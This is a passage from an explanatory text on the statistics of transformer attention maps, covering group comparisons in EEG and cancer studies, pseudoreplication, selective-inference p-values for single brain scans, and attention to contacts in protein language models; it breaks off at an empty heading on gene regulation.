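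A group test also does not identify the gene sets with the most attention, because it only tests whether attention differs between classes. If 950 weights sum to 1, their average is about 0.001. A gene set with a weight of 0.0010 in one class and 0.0012 in the other can be highly significant, while one with a weight of 0.2 in both classes is not. Shirae and colleagues describe the significant gene sets as "preferentially weighted", which better fits a gene set with a high weight in both classes.

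The significant KEGG sets for lung cancer include "Asthma" and "Staphylococcus aureus infection", and those for glioma include "Amphetamine addiction". Shirae and colleagues interpret the lung results as differences in immune activity. This is plausible, since many such sets share immune genes, but almost any list of significant gene sets will contain some that researchers could link to cancer.

Removing all the gene sets shows that together they improve prediction. For lung cancer, the cross-validated AUROC was 0.895 with images alone and 0.982 with the GO sets added. Testing whether the output depends on one particular set would require removing or replacing that set in the trained model.

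### Group differences without any training

A transformer calculates attention weights from its input, so if the input differs between two groups of patients, the weights will usually differ too, even in a network with random parameters.

Suppose a head divides its attention between a delta feature and an alpha feature. The score for alpha is always 0, and the score for delta is the size of the delta feature times w, a weight still at its random initial value. The delta feature averages 1.6 in patients and 1.0 in controls, with a standard deviation of 0.6 in both groups. If w is 0.5, the attention weight on delta is 0.69 for a typical patient and 0.62 for a typical control. If w is −0.5, the attention weights are 0.31 and 0.38.

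In this example, the attention weight always rises with the delta feature, or always falls if w is negative. Because the Mann-Whitney test depends only on ranks, a two-sided test gives the same p-value for attention as for the feature. If the feature follows a bell curve in each group and the groups are the same sizes as in the EEG study, that p-value would typically be about 0.0003. The head's attention separates the groups more clearly than the trained network's did, even though the head has learned nothing about dementia.

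The relation is less simple in a deep network, but a layer that responds to its input will tend to pass on some of the group difference. In the EEG study, attention to delta was higher in patients, as the researchers expected. This only weakly supports their interpretation, because a random w in the example gives the expected direction half the time.

Shuffling the labels while the model stays fixed does not help, because the Mann-Whitney p-value is already based on shuffled labels. It is the share of all possible label assignments that would give a result at least as extreme. Suppose three patients in one class have weights of 0.10, 0.12 and 0.14 on a gene set, and three in the other have 0.16, 0.18 and 0.20. Only one of the 20 ways to assign the labels puts the three largest weights in the second class, so the one-sided p-value is 0.05, whether it comes from a table or from shuffling.

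Both tests in the cancer study therefore have the same null hypothesis, that a gene set's weights have the same distribution in the two classes. Shirae and colleagues kept only the gene sets for which the first test clearly rejected this hypothesis, so they could expect the shuffles to reject it too. Both tests could also reject it for an untrained model.

### Controls that change the network

A stronger control must change what the network has learned. Adebayo and colleagues introduced two such controls for image classifiers in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). In one, they replaced the trained parameters with random ones, layer by layer, and checked whether the saliency maps changed. In the other, they retrained the network on randomly shuffled labels, which it could only memorise, and compared its maps with those of the network trained on the correct labels. Maps from some popular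 methods, such as guided backpropagation, looked much the same even with the upper layers randomised, so they cannot explain what those layers had learned.

Both controls can be adapted to a group comparison. With shuffled labels, the procedure would be:

1. Shuffle the diagnoses among the subjects and retrain the network from scratch on the same inputs.
2. Calculate every subject's attention score with the retrained network.
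3. Compare the scores of the true groups, the actual patients and the actual controls.
4. Repeat this many times, and count how often the difference is at least as large as the original one.

Step 3 has to compare the true groups. The inputs differ between these groups in every repetition, so the comparison measures the difference in attention that the inputs produce when the network has learned nothing about the real diagnosis. Comparing the shuffled groups would also remove the difference in inputs, which is the weakness of the test with a fixed model.

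Suppose the original difference is d = 0.7 and an experimenter retrains the network 99 times. If 30 of the retrained networks give a difference of at least 0.7 in either direction, p is (30 + 1)/(99 + 1) = 0.31, and the original difference is not evidence that the network learned anything about the disease. If none does, p is 0.01. Repeating the EEG study's 88-fold procedure 99 times would require 8,712 training runs. This may be feasible for such a small network, and using fewer folds would reduce the number of runs.

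Using random parameters takes much less compute because it requires no training. But attention in an untrained network is often close to uniform, so even a large d may correspond to a tiny difference in attention weights, and it is best to report both.

Later work criticised these controls. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), Yona and Greenfeld argued that the outcome depends on the task. If only one object stands out in an image, a good map may highlight it both before and after randomisation. Binder and colleagues (2023) pointed out that randomising a network from the top down leaves much of the signal from the lower layers intact, so even a faithful map need not change completely. They also found that noisy maps do better on the check, because noise changes easily.

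The first criticism also applies to EEG. A burst of delta activity might get high attention from an untrained head and also be what the trained network relies on. Failing the control would then leave the claim unproven but not refuted. Noise is less of a problem in a group comparison, because noisy attention scores would also vary more among the control networks, making a significant result harder to reach.

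Passing the control would mean that training on the real diagnoses changed how attention differs between the groups. But the output might still not depend on the attended feature, for instance if that feature's value vectors are close to zero.

### Segments, slides and patients

A group test assumes that its samples are independent. Counting several EEG segments from the same person as separate samples violates this assumption, an error called pseudoreplication. Segments from one person are usually more alike than segments from different people, so 58 segments contain much less information about a disease than 58 people would.

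Suppose a study has 20 patients and 20 controls, with 58 segments per person, and the groups' mean attention to some feature differs by d = 0.2. Each group then has 1,160 segments. If the segments were independent, t would be 0.2 / √(2/1,160) = 4.8, and p would be about 0.000002.

The correction depends on ρ, the correlation between segments from the same person. For n people with m segments each, the effective number of independent samples is

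n_eff = nm / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

If ρ is 0.5, the denominator is 1 + 57 × 0.5 = 29.5, and 1,160 segments are equivalent to only about 39 independent ones. Then t is 0.2 / √(2/39) = 0.9 and p is about 0.4. Raising n_eff much further would require more people, because however many segments each person contributes, n_eff can never exceed n/ρ, which is 40 in this example.

The mistake also produces many false positives, because it makes t too large by a factor of √29.5, or 5.4. If the groups did not differ, about 72% of such studies would still find a "significant" difference at the 0.05 threshold.

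The simplest remedy is to average each person's segments first, then compare the 20 averages in each group. In this example, averaging removes some of the variation, so d rises from 0.2 to 0.28, but t is still 0.9. Effect sizes for segments are therefore not directly comparable with those for people.

Jiang and colleagues avoided the problem by giving each person a single score. Otherwise, they would have compared 2,088 segments from Alzheimer's patients with 1,682 from controls, and even an effect size of d = 0.1 would have given t = 3.1. Consecutive segments share half of their data, so they are probably highly correlated.

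A study of ovarian cancer may not have avoided this problem. In *HRDPath*, Wu, Banda and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer-based model to recognise tumours with homologous recombination deficiency, a defect in DNA repair that makes certain drugs more effective. They used a separate program to measure the cell nuclei in regions with high attention, and compared 371 tissue slides from 82 patients with the defect to 349 slides from 70 patients without it. This is a good design because examining the tissue itself addresses whether the attended regions carry class information.

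In the tumours with the defect, the nuclei of cancer cells were rounder (d = 0.236), less elongated (d = −0.262) and more densely packed (d = 0.257). The p-values, corrected for multiple tests, were between 0.009 and 0.011. Wu and colleagues describe the effects as small.

These p-values suggest that the test treated slides as independent. With 371 and 349 independent slides, a d of 0.236 gives t = 3.2 and p of about 0.002 before correction. With 82 and 70 patients as the samples, the same d gives t = 1.5 and p of about 0.15, and correcting for multiple tests cannot lower it. Patients had 4.7 slides each on average, so if slides from the same patient correlate at 0.5, t is about 1.9 and p about 0.06. The differences may well be real, but the evidence is probably weaker than the published p-values suggest.

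The comparison also included 493 slides that Wu and colleagues had used to train the model. In those slides, the model may have given high attention to regions that happen to fit the known label, which is a form of selection bias.

They next ran an analysis that is more informative about the model, predicting the defect from the measured cell features alone. The best AUROC was 0.593, while the full model reached 0.846 on 29 test patients. Rounder and denser nuclei can therefore account for only a small part of the model's performance, however small their p-values are.

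### Significant differences of very different sizes

Ilinykh and Dobnik (2021), in *What Does a Language-And-Vision Transformer See*, had so much data that significance tests gave them almost no information. They studied a transformer that writes captions for photographs. Another network first detects 36 objects in each photograph, and the six layers of the transformer's visual part then compute attention between those objects. They grouped the objects by the meaning of their labels and called two objects related if they were in the same group, as a cow and its tail were. They compared the attention weights on related and unrelated pairs in the first and last layers, using 5,000 test images.

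Every difference in attention was significant, and so was every difference in the distance between the paired objects. Ilinykh and Dobnik recognised that this was due to the size of the samples, which ranged from about 600,000 to 3.8 million pairs, and calculated Cohen's d. The table shows its absolute values.

| Groups compared | d for attention weight | d for distance |
|---|---|---|
| First layer: related and unrelated pairs | 0.073 | 0.423 |
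| Last layer: related and unrelated pairs | 0.042 | 0.182 |
| Related pairs: first and last layer | 2.447 | 0.494 |
| Unrelated pairs: first and last layer | 2.586 | 0.292 |
| Related pairs in first layer, unrelated in last | 2.381 | 0.701 |
| Unrelated pairs in first layer, related in last | 2.661 | 0.096 |

The four large values in the middle column are all differences between layers. The average weight was about 0.2 in the first layer and nearly 1 in the last, so attention becomes much more concentrated with depth, whether or not the objects are related. Within a layer, related and unrelated pairs received almost the same attention. In the last layer, d was 0.042 and the standard deviation was about 0.17, so the average weights differed by about 0.007. Even this small difference would give a t of about 25 if the pairs were independent.

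The attention weights are not independent, since each image contributed about 300 pairs to the last-layer comparison and a higher weight from an object to one target leaves less for its other targets. But correcting for this would mainly affect the p-values. The effect sizes show that relatedness barely changes the strength of attention in either layer.

The distances give more support to Ilinykh and Dobnik's conclusion that the first layer links nearby related objects, such as a leg and the cat it belongs to, and the last layer links more distant ones. When Ilinykh and Dobnik trained the transformer on a uniform grid of image patches instead of detected objects, the difference in distance between the first and last layers nearly vanished (d = 0.082, compared with 0.402 for objects), so the pattern depends on the form of the input.

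A large effect size doesn't confirm an interpretation. In Ma and colleagues' study, "reasoning" features separated two kinds of text by about one standard deviation but still failed the falsification tests. Readers can at least use the effect size to judge whether there is a difference worth explaining.

### Agreement between cross-validation folds

In cross-validation, researchers divide the subjects into parts called folds. For each fold, they train a network on all the subjects outside the fold and test it on those inside. In five-fold cross-validation, any two training sets have three quarters of their subjects in common, so higher attention to a region in patients in all five folds does not count as five independent confirmations. One unusual patient is in four of the five training sets and can influence all four networks trained on them.

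The formula for correlated segments gives a rough estimate of how much evidence such agreement provides. If we averaged a measurement over each training set in five-fold cross-validation, any two averages would correlate at 0.75, and the five would be equivalent to 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.75) = 1.25 independent results. When each fold contains one of 88 people, any two training sets share 86 of their 87 people, and the 88 averages are equivalent to 1.01 independent results.

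Training a network involves chance, so its results vary more than an average does. When the folds use different random seeds, agreement between them is useful evidence that the result is not an accident of training, as with Wiegreffe and Pinter's repeated runs. It is much weaker evidence that the result would hold for new patients. The EEG study used 42 for all random seeds. If the program reset the seed for each fold, all 88 networks started from the same parameters, and even an accident of initialisation could appear in every fold.

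A small spread between folds can also mislead when the measure is accuracy. Raza, Mehmood and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Human Activity Recognition in Domestic Settings Using Ultra-Wideband Radar*, trained six kinds of network to recognise everyday activities, such as reading or drinking tea, from radar recordings of 30 people. In five-fold cross-validation, the transformer had an accuracy of 97.74 ± 0.30%. When Raza and colleagues divided the participants differently and repeated the training, accuracies shifted by several percentage points. One network remained clearly the worst, but the ranking of the other five changed.

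Pooling attention scores from different folds can create a group difference. Suppose the network in fold A gives the delta band a weight of 0.40 for everyone, and the network in fold B gives it 0.30 for everyone. Fold A contains eight patients and four controls, and fold B contains four patients and eight controls. The pooled averages are 0.367 for patients and 0.333 for controls, although each network gives both groups the same weight. Researchers can prevent this by keeping the proportion of patients equal in every fold, or by comparing patients with controls only within a fold.

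### Attention to missing peaks

The X-ray pattern of a powdered crystal is a series of peaks at different angles. Some symmetries forbid particular peaks, so crystallographers identify a crystal's symmetry partly by which peaks are missing. In *Attention Is Not All You Need for Diffraction*, Baggett, Friedman and colleagues (2026) trained transformers to sort these patterns into 99 groups, each defined by which peaks are absent.

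Attention maps could help show that the transformer had learned this rule, but Baggett and colleagues call the maps "suggestive only". In an early comparison, the transformers attended to small peaks as well as large ones, while a saliency map for a convolutional network highlighted mainly the tallest peaks. Baggett and colleagues note that this fits the idea that the transformers use weak clues to symmetry.

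Baggett and colleagues then examined six real mineral patterns with a later version of the model, which had classified three correctly and assigned the other three to a group with lower symmetry. The incorrect cases had somewhat more attention in the gaps between peaks, but they describe the contrast as "modest rather than decisive". Its direction is also hard to interpret. If attention to gaps helped the model recognise symmetry, one might expect more of it in the correct cases. But noise in a gap could both attract attention and make the model reject the higher symmetry.

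Six patterns would have been too few in any case, because with three in each group, even complete separation gives a two-sided p-value of 0.10. A larger comparison is possible. On a benchmark of 325 real patterns, this version of the model classified 31 correctly and assigned 191 to a lower-symmetry group. With groups of that size, the standard error of d would be about 0.19, small enough to detect a medium-sized difference. To test dependence directly, one could add a small artificial peak where the symmetry forbids one and see whether the prediction changes.

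Baggett and colleagues kept the maps in the supplement as diagnostics and did not use them as proof that the model bases its decisions on missing peaks.

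## Testing the attention map of a single brain scan

A doctor who examines one patient's scan has no groups to compare. For this situation, Shiraishi, Miwa and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical Test for Attention Map in Vision Transformer*, developed a test that gives a p-value for the region a vision transformer attends to in a single image. They applied it to brain scans with and without tumours.

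### Choosing a region and testing it on the same image

A z-test (which works like a t-test when the amount of noise is known) that compares the pixels in the attended region with the rest of the scan can produce too many false positives, because the network chose the region by processing the same pixels. Suppose a network attends to the brightest of 64 equal patches, and an image contains only noise. One patch is always the brightest by chance, and a z-test that compares it with the others gives p below 0.05 in about 80% of such images (1 − 0.975⁶⁴ = 0.80).

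Statisticians call this double dipping, and they call the methods that correct for it selective inference. In a simulation in *Inference conditional on selection*, Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026) picked the candidate with the highest measured value and calculated the usual 90% confidence interval for its true value. The interval contained the true value 89% of the time when there were strong real differences between candidates, but less than 1% of the time when there were none. Double dipping is therefore most misleading when there are no real differences to find, as in a healthy scan.

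The usual remedy is to choose a hypothesis with half of the data and test it with the other half. This is not feasible when the data consist of one image, as Katsuoka, Shiraishi and colleagues (2025) point out in *si4onnx*.

### From an image to a selective p-value

Shiraishi and colleagues model an image as X = μ + ε, where μ contains the unknown true intensity of every pixel and ε is Gaussian noise with a known covariance matrix, which describes how strong the noise is and how it correlates between pixels. They make no assumption about μ.

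They calculate the map with attention rollout, enlarge it to the size of the image and rescale it to run from 0 to 1. The attended region M is the set of pixels with values above a threshold, which was 0.6 in their experiments. Because of the rescaling, every map has a pixel with a value of 1, so even an image of pure noise has an attended region.

The null hypothesis is that the average true intensity is the same inside and outside M. The test statistic is

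z = (mean intensity inside M − mean intensity outside M) / standard deviation of this difference

Suppose an image has 256 pixels with independent noise of standard deviation 1, and the attended set M contains 40 of them. The difference in mean brightness between the pixels in M and the other 216 has a standard deviation of √(1/40 + 1/216) = 0.172. If the attended pixels are brighter by 0.43 on average, z is 2.5, and an ordinary two-sided test gives p = 0.012.

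That p-value compares the image with all the images that noise could have produced. The selective p-value compares it only with those in which the network would have selected exactly the same region:

p = P(|Z| > |z|, given that the attended region is M)

With M fixed, the difference in means is a weighted sum of pixel values, so its distribution is easier to describe. But the images that give region M still form a complicated set in 256 dimensions. Shiraishi and colleagues therefore also hold constant everything in the image that is statistically independent of z, which leaves a line of images, X(z) = a + bz. In the example, moving one unit along the line brightens every attended pixel by 0.145 and darkens every other pixel by 0.027.

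They then run the network on images along this line and record the values of z for which the region is still M. If the null hypothesis is true, Z follows a truncated normal distribution, which is a standard bell curve restricted to those values.

Suppose the network selects M only for z between 2.2 and 3.0. The area under the bell curve is 0.01255 between 2.2 and 3.0, and 0.00486 between 2.5 and 3.0. The selective p-value is 0.00486 / 0.01255 = 0.39, so a difference this large is common among noise images that make the network select M. If the network selected M for every z from 0.5 to 6, the same image would have a selective p-value of 0.0062 / 0.3085 = 0.02. The correction is small when the choice of region hardly depends on the noise.

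Shiraishi and colleagues prove that when the null hypothesis is true, the selective p-value is at most 0.05 in exactly 5% of the images that give region M. Neufeld and colleagues argue for conditional guarantees like this one, because a guarantee that holds only on average can fail in the cases where noise determined the selection. In another simulation, one candidate had a true value of 4 and all the others had 0. Bonferroni-corrected 90% intervals contained the winner's true value in 98% of all datasets, but in only 81% of those where the wrong candidate won.

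### Searching the line

Earlier selective tests for convolutional networks could calculate exactly where the region changes because these networks are piecewise linear functions of the image. The softmax in a transformer is not piecewise linear, so Shiraishi and colleagues search the line from −(10 + |z|) to 10 + |z| in steps of varying size.

Suppose a pixel has an attention value of 0.65 at some point on the line, and this value can change by at most 0.5 per unit of z. The pixel then can't reach the threshold of 0.6 within the next 0.1 units. If the region is M, the search can safely advance by the smallest such distance among all pixels. If the region is not M, it can't become M while any pixel stays on the wrong side of the threshold, so the search can advance by the largest distance among the wrong pixels. The steps range from 0.0001 to 0.2.

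Shiraishi and colleagues prove that the error in the p-value approaches zero as the minimum step shrinks and the search range grows. The proof requires a correct upper limit on how fast each pixel's attention can change, which they have to estimate. They set it to 1 close to the original image and to ten times the current slope elsewhere. If an estimate is too low, the search could jump over a short interval in which the region changes. They acknowledge that these estimates may not hold for every complex transformer, and that some may need smaller steps and more computation.

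### False positives and power

They trained vision transformers to distinguish pure noise from noise with a brighter area, then applied four tests to 1,000 new noise images in each setting. The settings varied in image size (64 to 4,096 pixels), network size (53,200 to 12.7 million parameters), and whether the noise was independent or correlated.

| Test | How it obtains the p-value | False positives kept to 5% in all settings |
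|---|---|---|
| Ordinary z-test | Ignores the selection of the region | No |
| Permutation test | Shuffles the pixels 1,000 times and recalculates the region and z each time | No |
| Bonferroni correction | Multiplies the ordinary p-value by the number of possible regions | Yes |
| Selective test | Uses the truncated normal distribution | Yes |

The selective test also kept its error rate at the 1%, 5% and 10% levels when the number of noise images rose to 10,000 per setting.

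The permutation test's failures probably come from correlated noise. Shuffling destroys the correlation between neighbouring pixels, which is also present in real scans. Averages over a region therefore vary less in the shuffled images than in the originals, and ordinary noise looks exceptional. If the noise were independent, the test should be valid, because a shuffled image would be exactly as likely as the original and the test accounts for the selection by recalculating the region for every shuffled image.

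The Bonferroni correction avoids false positives but makes real differences very hard to detect. An image with 256 pixels has 2²⁵⁶ possible regions, so z would have to be about 18.8 to reach significance. The 40 attended pixels in the example would have to be brighter than the rest by more than three standard deviations of the noise. Shiraishi and colleagues measured power on images with a planted area that was brighter by 1 to 4 standard deviations, and the selective test detected a difference much more often than Bonferroni at every level.

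### The brain scans

The real data were 939 brain images with tumours and 941 without. Shiraishi and colleagues used 100 tumour-free images to estimate the noise and 700 of each kind to train the classifier, which left 239 images with tumours and 141 without for testing. In one image with a tumour, the ordinary and selective p-values were both close to 0. In one without a tumour, the ordinary p-value was close to 0, but the selective p-value was 0.801.

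An earlier study by the same group, *Valid P-Value for Deep Learning-Driven Salient Region* (2023), found a similar contrast for saliency maps of convolutional networks. For a tumour-free image, the ordinary p-value was 0.03 but the selective p-value was 0.46. For an image with a tumour, the selective p-value was 0.0015.

These examples clearly show the problem with the ordinary test, but they are weaker evidence that the selective test works on scans, because Shiraishi and colleagues give p-values for individual images instead of an error rate for all 141 tumour-free ones. It is also unclear what would count as an error. They call the p-value of 0.801 a "true negative" because the image has no tumour, but the null hypothesis is that the true average intensity is the same inside and outside the attended region. A healthy brain has bright and dark structures, so these averages will almost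 never be equal, and a valid test could correctly reject the null hypothesis in a healthy scan.

A large selective p-value may also mean the test had little power. Suppose the true difference in the example corresponds to z = 2.5, so the attended region really is brighter. An ordinary test of a region chosen in advance would detect this about 71% of the time. If the network selects the region only for z between 2.2 and 3.0, the selective test reaches p < 0.05 only when z is above 2.88, which happens in about 14% of the images that give this region. Neufeld and colleagues describe this loss of power as the method's main statistical drawback. When the data only just led to a choice, conditioning on that choice can leave almost no information for the test. The selective p-value of 0.801 is therefore not evidence that the attended region is the same as the rest of the brain.

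### How much noise a scan contains

The p-value also depends on the assumed noise. If the noise in the example were half as strong, z would be 5, the range would run from 4.4 to 6, and the selective p-value would be 0.05 instead of 0.39. With twice the noise, the p-value would be 0.56.

In simulations, this is a minor problem. The test kept its error rate when Shiraishi and colleagues estimated the noise variance from the same image. Of the five kinds of non-Gaussian noise they tried, one made the test more cautious than necessary and three raised the error rate slightly. With the fifth, the exponentially modified normal distribution, which has a long tail on one side, the test no longer seemed to control its error rate. This may matter for MRI, where noise in dark areas is skewed.

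Deciding what counts as noise is harder on real scans. Healthy people's scans vary because of differences in anatomy as well as random variation from the scanner. If a researcher counts both as noise, a small p-value means roughly that the difference in brightness between two parts of the brain would be unusual in a healthy person. If the researcher counts only the scanner's variation, a small p-value means only that the difference is larger than the scanner's random error, which is true of almost any two parts of a brain.

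### Pixel intensity and the model's decision

Shiraishi and colleagues present the p-values as "reliable quantitative evidence indicators" for the decisions of a vision transformer. The test does not support this claim, because neither the hypothesis nor the test statistic involves the model's prediction. A scan could have a very bright attended region with a p-value close to 0 even if the classifier based its decision on something else.

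The proof is valid for any fixed network, including one with random parameters. A random network that happened to attend to bright pixels would get small selective p-values in scans with bright tumours, even though it had learned nothing about tumours. The test can also miss a region that matters. A tumour with the same average brightness as the rest of the brain but a different texture would not violate the null hypothesis. Shiraishi and colleagues suggest applying image filters first so that the test can compare other features.

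The test comes closest to showing whether the attended input carries class information, but it doesn't fully establish even that. A bright label in the corner of every scan would differ significantly from the rest of each image, but it would carry no class information because it appears equally in both classes.

The search along the line already runs the network on versions of the scan in which the attended region is brighter or darker. With little extra work, the experimenter could also record the predicted probability of a tumour for each version. The results would show how strongly the prediction responds to the region's brightness, which is some evidence about whether the prediction depends on the region. Deletion tests like those on breast scans would still be needed to measure the effect of removing the region.

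### Better comparisons for the attended region

Several later studies compare a region with something other than the rest of the image. Katsuoka and colleagues' software, si4onnx, can compare it with its immediate neighbourhood or with the same region in a reference image. The neighbourhood is often a better choice for brain scans, because "the rest of the image" includes the black background around the head. Using a healthy reference scan comes closer to answering the doctor's question, though two healthy people can also differ in the same place. The software works for saliency maps, segmentation and anomaly detection, as long as the network is piecewise linear.

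*Statistical Test for Saliency Maps of Graph Neural Networks via Selective Inference* (Nishino, Shiraishi and colleagues, 2025) applies the approach to EEG recordings, where comparing averages makes more sense. Participants watched a rapid series of images, and certain images caused a positive shift in voltage within the following second. The researchers divided that second into ten segments for each of 28 sensors, giving 280 segments per recording. A graph neural network, which passes information between neighbouring sensors and successive segments, classified the recordings. The test then compared the average voltage of the high-saliency segments with that of the low-saliency segments, and a voltage shift would produce a difference between these averages.

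Nishino and colleagues estimated the noise from 520 recordings per participant that were not expected to contain the shift, so it represents the brain's other activity. In their examples, the selective test gave a small p-value for a recording with the shift and a large one for a recording without it. The ordinary test gave misleadingly small p-values for recordings without the shift. When they modified the real data to make the null hypothesis true, the selective test maintained its intended false positive rate. Their method cannot be applied directly to graph transformers, which are not piecewise linear.

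Shiraishi, Miwa and colleagues (2026) extended their test to time-series transformers and applied it to EEG data as well as brain images in *Statistical Test for Attention in Transformers for Images and Time Series*.

Tissue slides require a different comparison because each slide consists of many patches and normal tissue varies a lot. *Statistical Testing for Multiple Instance Learning via Selective Inference* (Hashimoto, Nishino and colleagues, 2026) studies a model that uses attention weights to combine a slide's patches into one diagnosis. For each patch with an attention score above a threshold, the method finds the most similar patches in a separate collection of normal tissue. It uses the most central of these as a reference and measures the pixel-by-pixel distance between it and the attended patch. The selective p-value accounts for the choice of both patches, since both depend on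 the data.

This comparison is closer to what a pathologist wants to know, but its null hypothesis is that both patches have the same true value at every pixel. Two pieces of normal tissue never have their cells in identical positions, so the noise term must account for all the ordinary variation between normal patches. Even slightly underestimating the size of this noise could cause many false positives. For two fixed patches with 10,000 pixel values each, if the null hypothesis is true and the researcher underestimates the standard deviation of the noise by 2%, an ordinary test at the 5% level gives a false positive almost 90% of the time.

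Hashimoto and colleagues confirmed that their test controls false positives on simulated data and on data made from handwritten digits. For real slides, they report how often the test rejected the null hypothesis. They rightly do not call these figures error rates, because nobody knows the true signal in real tissue.

### Comparing attention with attention to noise

All these tests examine the content of the attended region. Chung and Laletin (2026), in *Regularizing Attention Scores with Bootstrapping*, test the attention scores themselves. They create a noise image whose pixels have the same mean and standard deviation as the original in each colour channel, and run the same vision transformer on it. A patch's p-value is roughly the share of scores in the noise image that exceed the patch's score. They then set the attention of non-significant patches to zero, which leaves a cleaner map.

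The test requires no assumption about the noise in the original image, and one noise image is usually enough. But testing every patch separately produces many false alarms. With the patch size Chung and Laletin used, an image of 224 × 224 pixels has 784 patches, so about 39 would have p below 0.05 even if the image were pure noise. They therefore also estimate a local false discovery rate, the probability that a given score comes from the noise distribution.

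A significant score means the patch received more attention than patches typically do in an image without structure. The patch could receive this much attention because it contains the object, or because it is an attention sink that forms only in structured images. Like the other methods, this test does not use the model's output.

Chung and Laletin tested the method by inserting a 100 × 100 pixel square of noise into photographs and measuring how much of the attention to the square the method removed. They kept only the photographs in which the square's average score was within one standard deviation of the average for noise images. This excludes the cases in which the meaningless square attracted unusually high attention, which is when a reader would most need the correction.

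## Protein and single-cell models compared with chance and with simpler predictors

A comparison with noise or chance can show that an attention pattern is not accidental, but not that attention was needed to find it, because a simpler calculation on the same data might find it too. Biology is a good field for studying this difference because laboratory experiments reveal which parts of a protein touch and which genes respond to one another.

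### Attention and contacts in proteins

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape. Protein language models are transformers trained to predict amino acids from the rest of the chain, without any data on the folded shape. *BERTology Meets Biology* (Vig, Madani and colleagues, 2020) examined whether these models' attention links amino acids that touch. It counted two amino acids as in contact if they lie within 8 ångströms of each other in the folded protein but at least six positions apart in the chain.

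For each head, they calculated the share of high attention weights that fall on pairs with a property f:

p(f) = (pairs with α > 0.3 that have property f) / (all pairs with α > 0.3)

If a head has 50 weights above 0.3 in a set of proteins and 20 of them connect amino acids in contact, its share is 40%. An amino acid can have at most three such weights, because its weights sum to 1. The same measure works for properties of a single amino acid, such as belonging to a binding site, where the protein attaches to other molecules. In that case, only the amino acid that receives the attention has to have the property.

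Vig and colleagues applied the measure to five models and 5,000 proteins per dataset. They left out attention to separator and classification tokens, the most obvious attention sinks. The table shows the head with the highest share in each model.

| Model | Number of heads | Share on contacts | Share on binding sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| TapeBert | 144 | 44.7% | 48.2% |
| ProtAlbert | 768 | 55.7% | over 50% |
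| ProtBert | 480 | 58.5% | 50.7% |
| ProtBert-BFD | 480 | 63.2% | 45.6% |
| ProtXLNet | 480 | 44.5% | 15.1% |
| Background frequency | | 1.3% | 4.8% |

The best heads, which are in the deepest layers, put 34 to 49 times as much of their high attention on contacts as a random choice of pairs would. Attention to binding sites is more widespread, and the average head in the first four models put 13% to 20% of its high attention on them.

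### What shuffled weights rule out

Vig and colleagues tested the shares against the background frequency, with a Bonferroni correction for the number of heads. The ten best heads of every model passed with p below 0.00001. The test is easy to pass for contacts. A head with 100 high weights, the minimum they allowed, would pass with a share of about 8%, and the test assumes that weights from the same protein are independent.

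Vig and colleagues also wanted a null model, and first considered a network with random parameters and a network trained on shuffled sequences. Neither produced a weight above 0.3. An untrained network spreads its attention almost evenly, so in a protein of 300 amino acids each weight is about 0.003. Concentrated attention therefore comes from training on real proteins. But the measure counts only high weights, so these networks gave no shares to compare. They describe another version of the measure that adds up all the weights, which would work with an untrained network.

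Instead, they took the attention weights from every head of the trained models and randomly rearranged each amino acid's weights across the protein, so that (0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 0.4, 0.0) might become (0.2, 0.0, 0.4, 0.3, 0.1). The shuffled maps are exactly as concentrated as the originals, but the high weights are in random positions.

This null model is stricter than the background frequency in one respect, because it preserves the number of high weights in each protein. For example, the amino acid cysteine makes up 1.3% of the data but receives 83.2% of the high attention from one TapeBert head, 11-6. After shuffling, it still receives 9.3%, probably because this head produces high weights mainly in proteins with many cysteines, where even a random choice often selects one. The gap between 9.3% and 83.2% shows that the head also attends selectively to cysteines within a protein.

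But shuffling destroys every regularity in where a head attends, so a head can beat this null model for reasons unrelated to the property. Amino acids that are close in the chain touch more often than distant ones, so a head that always attends seven positions ahead could beat the null model for contacts without any information about the protein's shape. This pattern could hardly produce a share of 63%, and shuffling weights only between pairs the same distance apart in the chain would rule it out.

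The evidence on binding sites is weaker. Vig and colleagues cite head 11-6 for both binding sites and positions that cells modify chemically after making the protein. About half of the head's high attention falls on binding sites, and 64% falls on the modified positions, which make up only 0.8% of all positions. But the head mostly attends to cysteines, which often bind metals or form bonds with one another, so it might score well on both properties by detecting a single amino acid. Comparing attended cysteines with other cysteines in the same protein would show whether the head does more than detect cysteine.

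Vig and colleagues call their analysis "purely associative" and do not claim to explain any prediction. They show that attention differs between pairs in contact and other pairs. Because the contacts come from structures measured in laboratories, the analysis also shows that the attended pairs carry real information about the structures. It does not test whether the models' predictions depend on these pairs.

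### Simpler predictors of contacts

Biologists were predicting contacts from sequences before protein language models existed. When two amino acids touch, a change in one often requires a compensating change in the other, so the two positions vary together across related proteins. Inverse-covariance methods measure this joint variation after controlling for all other positions. *Protein contacts are already in the attention* (Thorstenson, 2026) cites a benchmark by Zhang and colleagues in which such a method had a precision of 0.61, meaning that 61% of its top-ranked pairs were contacts. The Categorical Jacobian, which uses a protein language model, reached 0.80.

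The Categorical Jacobian directly measures how much a model's output at one position depends on the input at another, without using attention weights. It replaces each amino acid in turn with the 19 alternatives and records how the model's predictions at all other positions change. Thorstenson compared it with a plain average of a few attention heads, selected using ten proteins of known structure. On 29 proteins chosen to be unlike the training data, the average of the heads was more precise by nine percentage points.

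Attention therefore probably contains more information about contacts than inverse covariance does, although this evidence is indirect because it relies on the Categorical Jacobian. Both methods find contacts, so high attention and measured dependence must coincide on many pairs. Both also scored 30 to 36 percentage points lower on the new proteins than on a benchmark of more familiar ones. Thorstenson treats this drop as an upper limit on how much overlap with the training data had inflated earlier results, since the new proteins may also be harder.

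*Sampling at intermediate temperatures is optimal for training large language models* (2026) studied small transformers whose parameters were sampled at different "temperatures", which control how closely the models fit the training data. The temperatures that gave the best contact maps did not give the best predictions of the protein sequence.

Protein researchers also routinely correct for positions that score highly with every partner. The average product correction subtracts what the averages of a pair's row and column would predict:

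corrected sᵢⱼ = sᵢⱼ − (mean of row i × mean of column j) / overall mean

The correction keeps only information specific to the pair. If every score is just one number for position i multiplied by another for position j, the corrected scores are all zero. The corresponding problem for attention between genes, that scores can reflect each gene separately rather than the pair, turned out to be decisive.

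### Gene regulation and co-expression

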